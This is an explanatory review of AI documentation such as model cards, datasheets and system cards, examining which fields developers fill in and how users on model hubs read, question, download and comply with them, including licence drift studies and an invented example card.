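# Which parts of AI system documentation are read and acted upon

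## What AI documentation contains and what counts as using it

AI documentation is what a developer (the person or organisation that builds an AI model or system) writes about its own product, including what the product is for, what data went into it, how it did in tests and where it fails. Some documentation is a single page beside the model on a public website, some is more than fifty pages long, and some goes to a government office.

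AI documentation took its present form in 2018, when two overlapping groups of researchers, many of them at Google and Microsoft, proposed standard templates for models and datasets. They reasoned that deployers, who put models to use but often didn't build them, cannot see a model's faults by looking at it, so the builder should write them down. Companies and regulators have since taken up the idea. It works only if somebody reads the documents and decides differently as a result, and researchers have studied this much less than how to write the documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) left the question of how readers interpret and use the cards to future work. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies and still found little direct evidence that documentation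 improves outcomes.

### The documents and their fields

A model card is a short description of one trained model. Mitchell and colleagues wanted it to be one to two pages long, with nine sections: model details (developer, date, version, type, licence, contact), intended use, factors that may change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended-use section also names out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. They cared most about results broken down by group, because an average can hide a failure. For example, in their sample card for a smile detector, the model's "smiling" predictions were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups.

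The datasheet does the same job for a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics. Their datasheet has about fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Similar formats include the fact sheets, data statements and dataset nutrition labels that *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) catalogues.

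A system card covers a whole product, including the filters, interfaces and data connections around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, sorts a system card's contents into four categories: overview and intended use, model and data details, evaluation results, and limitations and known biases. The cards that OpenAI and Anthropic issue with their leading models heavily emphasize safety tests, some of them run by outside evaluators. Names don't reliably indicate a document's contents, though. Meta used "system card" for 22 plain-language explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank posts, while Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note.

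A rule sets the fields of a regulatory filing, and an authority can demand the answers. The fields typically cover the firm's identity and the system's purpose, data and tests. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the fields of model and data cards to duties in what was then the draft EU AI Act, such as describing data sources, disclosing copyrighted data and running standard benchmarks. A US health rule listed 31 items for predictive tools in certified health record software. Voluntary documents have no fixed list yet, although *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) works from a proposed draft standard of September 2025 that has one template for datasets and another for models.

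Here is an invented card for an imaginary model, RepairSort, which a software firm offers to housing associations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | RepairSort 2.1, text classifier, March 2026; commercial use allowed; contact address |
| Intended use | Marks tenants' written repair requests as urgent or routine, for a dispatcher to review |
| Out-of-scope use | Requests shorter than ten words; closing a request without human review |
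| Training data | 210,000 requests in English to four landlords, 2019–2024 |
| Evaluation | Marks 94% of urgent requests as urgent; wrongly marks 10% of routine requests as urgent |
| Evaluation by group | Tenants writing in a second language: 12 of 17 urgent requests marked as urgent |
| Limitations | No tests on transcripts of phone calls |

### The readers

Mitchell and colleagues named seven audiences, from machine learning practitioners to people affected by a model's decisions. Sorting readers by the decision they have to make is more useful.

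An engineer choosing a model wants to know whether it will run, whether the licence permits the intended use and whether it scores better than the alternatives. Procurement and governance staff decide whether the organisation may buy the model, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect them to look most closely at the origin and legality of the data. Front-line users, such as the dispatcher in the RepairSort case, must decide whether to trust a particular output. Auditors check the developer's claims against evidence, while regulators check whether the document complies with the rules. Incident investigators want to know what the developer knew and when. Journalists and outside researchers look for claims they can test or differences between firms' disclosures.

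These people need different fields. Winecoff and Bogen describe work on a documentation format for health data in which machine learning experts looked first at the dataset's composition, while health experts wanted details of diagnosis and collection. The ten-word limit in the RepairSort card matters most to the dispatcher, who will probably never see the card.

Readers also differ in whether they can ask the writer a question. Winecoff and Bogen report that, within a company, many practitioners skim a document and then take their questions to a meeting. Skimming counts as using the document if it leads to a good question. A deployer at another company usually has nobody to ask about information missing from the card.

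### From a filled field to a changed decision

Documentation affects a decision only if someone fills in a field and a reader opens the document, reads that field, understands it, and decides differently because of it. RepairSort can fail at any of these five steps. People arguing about transparency often assume that users knew something because the developer disclosed it.

Even if the developer fills in every field honestly, the housing association's engineer may open the card only to check the licence and copy a code sample, scrolling past the out-of-scope uses. Or the engineer may install the model from a colleague's script and never open the card, which is ordinary behaviour. One of the ten experts interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) remarked that some people read all the documentation first and others read it only when they run into a challenge.

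Suppose a manager reads the evaluation field carefully and concludes that 94% of the requests marked urgent really are urgent. The figure is actually the share of urgent requests that the model catches. If 50 of 1,000 requests are urgent, the model catches 47 of them, but it also marks 95 of the 950 routine requests as urgent. Only 47 of the 142 urgent marks are right, about one in three. The manager has read the field but will staff the emergency team based on a misunderstanding. The result for second-language writers, 12 of 17 or 71%, is also easy to misread, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 87%. One expert interviewed by Crisan and colleagues made this kind of mistake, judging that a model did well on a subgroup before noticing the small sample size. Non-specialists can misunderstand more basic information. Winecoff and Bogen cite a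 study in which a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose, even with the documentation in front of them.

A reader may understand the documentation and still change nothing. The manager works out the false alarms, but the association has signed the contract, and its software cannot send short messages straight to a person. Similarly, in another experiment in Winecoff and Bogen's review, practitioners who had a datasheet were more likely than those without one to raise ethical problems with a dataset unprompted, but both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan of action.

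The last step is hard to observe because a reader who checks the licence, finds it acceptable and goes ahead has used the card but makes the same decision as someone who never opened it. The proper test is whether a different entry would have led to a different choice, and almost no data source records that.

### What each kind of evidence measures

Researchers have approached the question from at least eight directions. Most of them reach only one or two of the five steps.

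| Evidence | Step it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fill rates (share of documents with any content in a field) | Filling in | No information about readers, and little about accuracy |
| Questions that users post | Reading and understanding | Satisfied readers and non-readers both stay silent |
| Downloads | A decision to try the model | No link to any field, or even to the card |
| Interviews | Reading and understanding | People describe habits from memory, or guess what others would do |
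| Experiments | Understanding and deciding | Participants read because the researcher asks them to |
| Access logs (who opened a document, and when) | Opening | An open page may go unread |
| Compliance counts | Filling in | A complete form can still be uninformative |
| Case records from audits, courts and investigations | Deciding | Only unusual cases leave a record |

Fill rates are the most common evidence because software can collect them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched 32,111 cards for keywords that signal each section. Keyword searches scale well, but they count a stock phrase the same as a careful paragraph, and model-building software had written about 85% of the environmental sections they found. Human raters do not entirely solve this problem. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*,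 tried to judge how well cards described their models, but raters disagreed too much, so the study used yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) improves on this by grading depth as well as presence in 100 cards, but it still measures only what was written.

Downloads seem closer to behaviour, but people tend to read too much into them. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models and compared downloads before and after. A rise would show that better-documented models attract more use, but not which section of the card caused it or whether anybody read any of it. Bhat and colleagues report more than 22 million downloads a month for a single language model in 2022, and it is hard to believe that each was a separate human choice. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popularity, measures the length of cards and the presence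 of links and code, and acknowledges that these features cannot distinguish a card that is merely long from one that explains limitations.

Other studies examine whether the documents contain anything worth using. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, went through 20 model cards and datasheets sentence by sentence and found plenty that software engineers could turn into formal requirements. Whether engineers actually do so is best studied in the workplace. Of the 51 works in Winecoff and Bogen's list, only seven studied practitioners there, and some of those concern writing documentation more than reading it.

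Any website that hosts model cards can log how often they are opened, but hosts rarely publish these logs for AI documents. This is probably because logs contain personal data, can reveal which customers are considering which products, and give a developer little to gain from disclosing that few people opened its safety report. The logs would also be hard to interpret. On Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, the card appears on the model's landing page, so everyone who visits the page counts as opening the card, whatever they came for. A program that fetches the model directly never loads the page, and a PDF can be shared across a whole department after a single logged download.

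### Uses that need no routine reader

Documentation can be useful with no regular readers at all, in two ways that reading statistics miss.

Documentation can make its writer think. Gebru and colleagues describe careful reflection as its primary objective for dataset creators. They advise reading through all the questions before collecting any data, and they oppose automating the answers. In their trials, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when an early version grouped them in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other stages.

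Bhat and colleagues built a tool that displays the sections of a model card, with short explanations and examples, beside the code a data scientist is writing. Sixteen people then revised a model and its card, eight with the tool and eight without. Three of those with the tool added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input. None of those without it did, though they had also learned about model cards beforehand. The groups were very small and each task took about twenty minutes, so the study gives only a hint that prompts change what people write down, and no evidence that they change the models people build.

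The other use of documentation is as a record for later checking. An auditor can rerun a model to measure its errors, but cannot learn that way who approved a release, which risks the team considered or why it chose one dataset over another. Winecoff and Bogen stress that developers forget such things unless they note them at the time, and that reconstructing them afterwards is slow and prone to error. A field that nobody opens for three years may therefore still be worth filling in, if it was accurate and carries a date and a version number. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card shows results for versions 1 and 5 of a toxic-comment classifier side by side, so a later reader can see that version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

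Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. An investigator who wants to check RepairSort's 94% figure will therefore need the test requests themselves.

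## Which fields developers fill in and which they leave empty

Developers usually document how they built a model and how to run it. They much less often document how well it works, where it fails and what it shouldn't be used for. Most counts since 2022 show roughly this pattern, although the rates depend heavily on which models the researchers picked and what they accepted as a completed field.

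### Counts on Hugging Face

Liang and colleagues published their count in 2024, but it describes Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, when 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card. They used a keyword search to sort about 90% of sections into categories. For instance, a section that mentioned CO2 went under environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
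|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers filled in the sections on intended uses and getting started at rates between those for limitations and training. Since most models had no card, only about 7% of all models on the site had a limitations section.

The evaluation figure is probably somewhat too low, because Liang and colleagues removed tables from the cards before analysing the text, and developers often put test results in tables.

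Liang and colleagues also found that the gap was widening, with the fill rate for training rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week and the rate for limitations falling by nearly 0.3. They interpreted this as growing reluctance to discuss limitations, but software could produce the same trend. The most common theme in the training sections was the settings of the training run, in sentences a program can write, such as "The following hyperparameters were used during training". If more people upload models with machine-written cards, the share of cards with a limitations section falls even if no developer has become more reluctant.

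Model cards are more common now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them on 67% of roughly 1.9 million models. Half of these cards had fewer than about 240 words, too few to cover nine sections in much detail.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest recent count, covering 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. A program used each model's page and files to build an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the model's ingredients, licence and documentation. The fields for limitations, environmental impact and responsible use were weak or missing. The required fields were complete for every model, but little of that is due to developers, because those fields mostly identify the model and the program can fill them in itself. The program may also miss a limitation that a developer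 mentioned in an ordinary paragraph.

*AI Transparency Atlas* found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of its 100 Hugging Face cards, which seems to contradict the findings above. The most likely explanation is the choice of cards, which were picked to span different types and sizes of model and so don't represent a site full of obscure uploads. Even in this sample, more than 80% of the cards had nothing on how the model arrives at its outputs (interpretability).

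### Popular models

In Liang and colleagues' count, the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all model cards. The difference is larger for datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 7,433 non-empty dataset cards on Hugging Face in March 2023. It found all five recommended sections in 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

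The relationship between downloads and documentation disappears when obscure models are excluded, which weakens the case that readers' demand drives documentation. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference in documentation between a sample of Hugging Face's 100 most downloaded models and a sample of the next 270. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted governance-related keywords in the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The developer's identity was a much better predictor: Meta and Google used many such terms, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models.

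Models in real use therefore tend to have longer cards than the many neglected uploads, but among models in use, popularity does not predict card length. Well-staffed laboratories tend to produce both good models and long cards, which could explain the first pattern even if no reader asked for the cards.

### What a filled field contains

Bhat and colleagues turned the original model card proposal into 22 questions and applied them by hand to 132 documents: 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub pages that did not claim to be model cards. Only four items appeared in more than half of the documents: the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses, and the kind of data it is meant for. Out-of-scope uses appeared in 32%, and some discussion of ethics or bias in 35%. Fewer than 10% described a process for dealing with ethical problems, and fewer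 than 10% reported measuring one.

Companies did best, scoring highest on 11 of the 22 questions. On Hugging Face, only one card discussed ethics or bias. Some of the missing information was in academic papers that 45 of the documents linked to but did not summarise. The raters did not follow these links, and a deployer in a hurry may not either.

Many of the filled fields were vague. One developer described a model as a Dutch language model but didn't say whether it suited news, reviews or social media posts. Nvidia's card for a model that finds people and bags in images is far more useful. It lists the conditions in which the model may fail, so an engineer can check a camera against them. They include objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and poor light.

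Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' count, 89% of the filled limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they give an engineer little to test. Only about half of the sections discussed limits of the training data, and about half discussed limits of the model itself.

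Developers may fill in a section but write little in it. Most of the top 100 dataset cards had every recommended section, but Yang and colleagues found that the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, while the descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 70%.

### Large commercial developers

Hugging Face offers little information about companies that sell access to their models without releasing them. The best source on those companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

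The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because 55 of the indicators were new and only 9 stayed the same. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, meeting 15% of the indicators on average. The next lowest averages were 25% for how much people use the model and for what, 26% for the computing power used to build it, and 29% for its impact, which covers who uses it and in which products. Information on data is also missing for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

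Companies disclosed much more about rules and product terms than about risks and safeguards. All 13 published terms of use, a change log, and lists of permitted and prohibited uses. Twelve published tests of what their models can do. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results alongside the model, and only three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. No company reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which readers need to know to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

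Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has disclosed the most, in an analysis of a million consumer conversations. IBM and Writer reported that they lack key information about downstream use because deployers do not share it. None of the 100 indicators covers whether anybody reads the documents.

Six companies submitted no report, so the project's researchers searched the companies' public documents and also ran an AI agent over the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant passages, and people had to check its work. If specialists can spend weeks on the task and still overlook that much, a deployer with only an afternoon will probably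 overlook more.

### Whether current cards serve downstream governance

Chae and colleagues used their count of 500 models in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The original developers usually cannot see what happens to a model after someone downloads it, so they have to include any guidance or restrictions with the files.

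| Item | Models, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Model card in any form | 498 |
| Explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific content | 376 |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 |

The first part of the argument is that cards give people poor information. Developers write that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests they ran or the conditions in which its safeguards fail. They also rarely disclose whether they trained it on another model's outputs, so a deployer cannot tell where its refusal behaviour came from. The second part is that most cards set no rules, since only 21% refer to an acceptable use policy. The third is that the rules that do exist are often not binding. About 61% of the models carry permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights and leave little legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but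 neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card covering a model's ancestry, safety training and test results. They also propose standard use policies and licences that incorporate them.

The legal argument is convincing and does not depend on anyone reading the card closely. The informational argument is weaker. The safety count relies on keywords, and 256 of the 500 models matched a term in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Half of the site's most popular models are unlikely to come with a weapons assessment, so the keywords probably also match a lot of unrelated text. The study also has no data on downstream developers, so it cannot show that they looked for the missing information or would have acted on it. A new template may fare no better than the old one, since most developers in Bhat and colleagues'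 sample left out the out-of-scope uses that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2018.

### Why a field is empty

Chae and colleagues found no link between downloads and governance documentation, and conclude that the documentation is not "demand-driven". That fairly describes how developers behave, but readers may still want the information.

According to the RepairSort card, the model caught 12 of 17 urgent requests from tenants writing in a second language. The firm might have left this entry blank because no housing association had ever asked for it, because it had no test requests from such tenants and no budget to collect and label them, or because it had the result and disliked how 71% looked beside 94%. The card would have been identical in all three cases, so a count of empty fields would not show why the entry was missing.

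There is some evidence for each explanation. Effort clearly matters. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which users found the limitations and uses sections hardest to write. A Hugging Face employee with a research background wrote detailed cards for their download experiment, and each took about 40 minutes. That is manageable for one important model but a lot for someone who uploads dozens. The few environmental sections exist mainly because software wrote them, which suggests that developers will accept a field that takes them no effort, whether or not anyone reads it.

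Developers often leave a field empty because no one has produced the information it asks for. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models draft cards from research papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. The drafts of the ethics field were unusually similar, mostly because the sources contained so little about ethics. Better writing software won't help fill such a field, because someone has to produce the missing information first.

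Embarrassment, or at least legal caution, would naturally explain some of the gaps at large companies. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason to withhold information about training data, and the risk of being sued as a reason to publish fewer risk results than capability results. The contrast between twelve companies and four fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that investors and journalists ask for capability scores and few people ask for the rest.

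Companies do disclose more when asked. In 2024, when the index team first requested reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, the index led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft. The three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more assurance because they take on the model's risks. But Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39, so these four companies are weak evidence for that explanation. Requests are also less effective if companies can ignore them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

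A filled-in field is also unreliable evidence that readers want it, as the machine-written training sections show. The best candidate for a field that exists because of demand is the section on how to use a dataset, which Yang and colleagues found in a third of dataset cards even though the recommended structure did not include it. Developers presumably added it because people kept needing the instructions. But instructions are also quick to write and make nobody look bad, so we can't tell from the count whether the section reflects demand or convenience.

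## What users ask, download and obey on model hubs

Users leave public evidence of their behavior on model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face that host models. They post questions, download some models more than others, and sometimes share software, which outsiders can check for compliance with the terms of the models it uses. This evidence reflects reading more closely than a count of completed documentation fields does, because users had to want or do something to produce it. But it is skewed, because satisfied readers rarely post.

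### What people ask

Since 2022, model pages on Hugging Face have had a tab where users can ask the developer questions. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, gathered 23,188 discussions from these tabs in January 2024. They excluded models with no likes or no downloads, very short posts, and posts in languages other than English. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify posts containing questions, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a test sample. This left 11,278 discussions.

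Two of the researchers manually reviewed a random sample of 372 discussions and found 419 questions. They matched each question to the part of Mitchell and colleagues' model card template where the answer would belong. A card that followed the template would have answered 178 of the questions (42.5%).

| Section of the template | Questions | Share of the 178 | Share of all 419 |
|---|---|---|---|
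| Model details | 88 | 49.4% | 21.0% |
| Intended use | 38 | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| Training data | 27 | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Quantitative analyses | 13 | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| Evaluation data | 8 | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Metrics | 4 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Factors, ethical considerations, caveats | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Within these sections, training details and primary intended uses drew 28 questions each, papers and other resources 22, the licence 21, and the training datasets 20. Training drew many questions even though developers fill in that section more often than most others, but many training sections are automatically generated lists of settings, and users also wanted the training code and, for compressed models, the compression method. The licence field is only one line long but accounts for one question in twenty. Users asked what the licence said, whether it allowed commercial use, and whether they could host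 the model elsewhere.

Nobody in the sample seems to have asked what they shouldn't do with a model. Under intended use, 28 questions were about primary uses, and most of these were technical, such as whether a user could adapt the output to a particular job. Another ten were classed under out-of-scope uses, but seven of them were about how one model differed from another and three were requests for help choosing one.

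The template had no section for more than half of the questions. The largest group, 82 questions, was about running the model, including how to load it, word the input and interpret the output. Another 41 were about specific errors, 36 about future versions, 19 about memory or hardware, and 16 about fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data). Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on usage and hardware, which would have covered another 101 questions and raised the share that a complete card could answer from 42.5% to about 67%. Mitchell and colleagues designed their card to report how a model performs and for whom, not how to run it, but many people who open a model's page evidently want instructions first.

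Toma and colleagues write in their abstract that 40.1% of the questions "remain open without any response", but that figure is a share of only the discussions still marked open. These unanswered discussions make up 28.8% of all 11,278, and adding the few that somebody closed without replying brings the total with no response to 31%. Of the 7,782 answered discussions, 4,820 got a reply within 24 hours. After a day without a reply, a question will probably never get one. An engineer choosing between two models this week can therefore rely on the developer to answer what the model card doesn't only some of the time.

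### What nobody asks

The bottom row of the table is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that model cards are a safety measure. None of the 419 questions belonged under ethical considerations, caveats, or factors that may change performance. One question belonged under results for intersecting groups, such as older men, although Mitchell and colleagues cared most about results by group.

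A sample of this size can easily miss a topic that makes up half a percent of questions. But Toma and colleagues also used software to sort the full set of discussions by topic, with similar results. The largest topics included running the image generator Stable Diffusion (843 posts), requests for a compressed file format (616), loading errors (523), running out of memory (521) and the maximum length of input (515). Training data had 353 posts, licences 310, and evaluation scores 186. The topic closest to safety was sexually explicit material and censorship, with 63 posts. The software required at least 60 posts to form a topic and left 3,790 discussions unsorted, so those could include a few dozen posts about bias.

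People mostly post questions when they are stuck, so the questions measure which gaps in documentation stop work. A missing limitations section stops almost nobody's work, so a lack of questions about it doesn't show that nobody wants it. If RepairSort's card omitted the input format, the engineer could not run the program and would have to ask somebody that day. But the program would run without the card's result for tenants writing in a second language, so the engineer would have no reason to ask about it.

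There is some evidence that users have concerns they don't ask about. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people who load Hugging Face models in code they share on GitHub, a website for publishing software, and 50 people who publish models. Each respondent picked three main worries about reusing models. Among the 95 users, 42% chose performance that falls short of the developer's claims, 32% incomplete or unclear documentation, 23% licence violations, and 20% hidden bias in the outputs. The comparison with the posts that Toma and colleagues collected is loose, because the survey reached different people more than two years later, but it does show that some users worry about hidden bias.

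### Questions the card had already answered

Toma and colleagues also looked up the version of each card that was online before the question was asked. In 22 cases the answer was already there, sometimes in the tags at the top of the page and sometimes on the card of an earlier model that the developer had built on.

These 22 cases are the closest the hub data come to direct evidence that a field went unread. They don't give a failure rate, because we don't know how many people found the same answers and moved on. They also suggest that it matters where information appears. A user who downloads a compressed copy of a model may not realise that its limitations are described on the original model's page.

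Ajibode and colleagues asked model publishers and users where various pieces of information belong, and the two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of 20 items. For example, 67.5% of publishers put the training configuration in the README, the main text file that accompanies a model, while 42% of users look for it in a separate configuration file. Some of this disagreement is probably about names. The researchers treat the README and the model card as different places, and report that publishers put test results in the README while users expect them in the model card. On Hugging Face the model card is the README file, so a publisher and a user who gave those two answers may have had the same page in mind.

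### What much-downloaded models have in common

Download counts reflect far more people than questions do. *Learning From the Best* started with all 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 and kept the 66,909 that were at least six months old, were at least 300 megabytes and had at least two likes. It then compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80% on 31 features.

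The median card of a heavily downloaded model had 451 words, against 234 for the rest. Heavily downloaded models also had more blocks of example code and more links to GitHub and to research papers. Of the 31 features, 28 differed significantly between the two groups, but with this many models almost any difference is statistically significant. The differences were small, and none reached the conventional threshold for a medium effect. Card length differed most among the numerical features. If you picked one model from each group at random, the heavily downloaded one would have the longer card about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

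Three documentation features fell below the threshold for even a small effect: whether the model's machine-readable labels declared a licence, test results or a training dataset. Users may still consider licences, because the study did not compare licence terms, and the presence of a licence can't separate the groups if most models in both declare one.

The features predict downloads better in combination. A program that used 26 of them ranked a much-downloaded model above a little-downloaded one 86% of the time. Scrambling the card lengths lowered its score by 3.5 percentage points, more than scrambling any other feature.

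None of this shows that longer cards attract users. Well-staffed developers could again explain the pattern, or popularity could lead to longer cards, as users ask how to run a model and the developer adds the answers. The study makes no causal claim, and because it measured cards and downloads at the same time, it can't show which came first. Settling the question requires an intervention, such as Liang and colleagues' test of adding cards to existing models.

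Labels that name a model's task and software library were more common among models with many downloads, but they had almost no relationship with likes, which a person has to click. Programs use these labels to find and load models. They may be the most consistently read fields on the site, mostly by software.

None of the 31 features covers limitations or intended use. However, the researchers read 18 popular cards by hand, and a keyword check found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Seventeen of the 18 had example code. The researchers read no unpopular cards for comparison, and the 18 had a median length of over 1,000 words, more than twice that of popular cards in general. The result therefore shows little more than that popular cards can include such content.

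When Ajibode and colleagues asked users what was critical in choosing a model, 40% named its size, 37.5% its documentation, 35% its licence, 26% benchmark results and 22% example code. "Documentation" was a single item that could mean the usage instructions or the limitations. Judging by the questions on Hugging Face, users probably meant mostly the instructions. The licence is the only traditional field that users rate highly by name.

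### Whether developers keep to licences

Compliance is also easier to check for the licence than for any other field, because a licence sets specific requirements, such as naming the author, passing on the terms or not selling the result. Researchers can trace a dataset to the models trained on it and the applications that load those models, and compare the licence terms at each step.

An engineer who follows the licence listed on a model hub could still break the terms set by the dataset's creator. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 widely used collections of text for fine-tuning language models, containing 1,858 datasets. Annotators searched the creators' papers and repositories for the licence that applied to each dataset, rather than to the accompanying code. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified", and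 their search reduced this to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creator had chosen, and the hub's version was often more permissive.

Practitioners told Longpre and colleagues that they consider more than the licence, including who made the dataset and whether other developers already use it. Other developers' use is a poor guide if they chose the dataset in the same way.

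Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, looked for what they call licence drift, the loss of obligations as data and models are reused. They collected the labels of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models in April 2025. For 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, they searched GitHub for code that mentioned the model, then analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just name it in a comment. They found 136,375 software projects this way. They used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each project's licence files, and a set of rules to check whether the licences at the two ends of each link were compatible.

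| Link | Pairs compared | In conflict | Under an EU tool's rules | Under an earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The headline figure of 35.5% depends heavily on the rules used to identify conflicts. In about 85% of the conflicts between models and applications, the model has a licence written for machine learning, which typically forbids certain uses, and the application has a permissive licence such as MIT. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because the application's licence omits the restrictions. The other two sets of rules largely don't cover machine learning licences, which is probably why so few conflicts are found under them.

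Both positions are legally defensible, but the 35.5% is weak evidence of disobedience. A programmer can put their own code under the MIT licence and still use the model only in permitted ways. Jewitt and colleagues themselves say the common duty is to include the model's terms with the application, even where the application's code has another licence. They also report that only 0.4% of applications using such models carry a licence of the same category, but a low figure is to be expected because hardly anyone would choose a model licence for ordinary software. Choosing a different licence for the application would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts.

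The link from dataset to model is better evidence of whether people obey licences. Share-alike licences require anyone who builds on a work to release the result on similar terms, but only 3.9% of models trained on share-alike datasets had such terms. Non-commercial terms were kept in 20.7% of cases. Even this evidence is limited, because lawyers haven't settled whether a model counts as a derivative of its training data.

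Some developers know about this uncertainty and rely on it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found 14 online posts asking whether it was legal to use models trained on non-commercial datasets. One person replied that more or less everyone assumes that data licences don't extend to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used software library that supplies such models, called it "a subjective matter of comfort". The people asking had read the licence field, or at least knew what it contained, and were mostly advised to carry on. Peng and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it shows that some readers understand a licence term and disregard it, which counts of licence labels can't show.

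Permissive licences make a cleaner test because their main duty is light. Anyone who passes on the work must include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people did this in chains where the dataset, the model and the application all carried a permissive label.

| | Items checked | With licence text and copyright notice |
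|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 74.2% |

Most of the datasets and models had only the licence label, and 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. The high rate on GitHub suggests that programmers know the convention and that something about the hub discourages it. My best guess is that the cause is the form itself, since a developer on Hugging Face can declare a licence with one line at the top of the card, and the page then displays it as if nothing more were needed. Jewitt and colleagues don't test this explanation.

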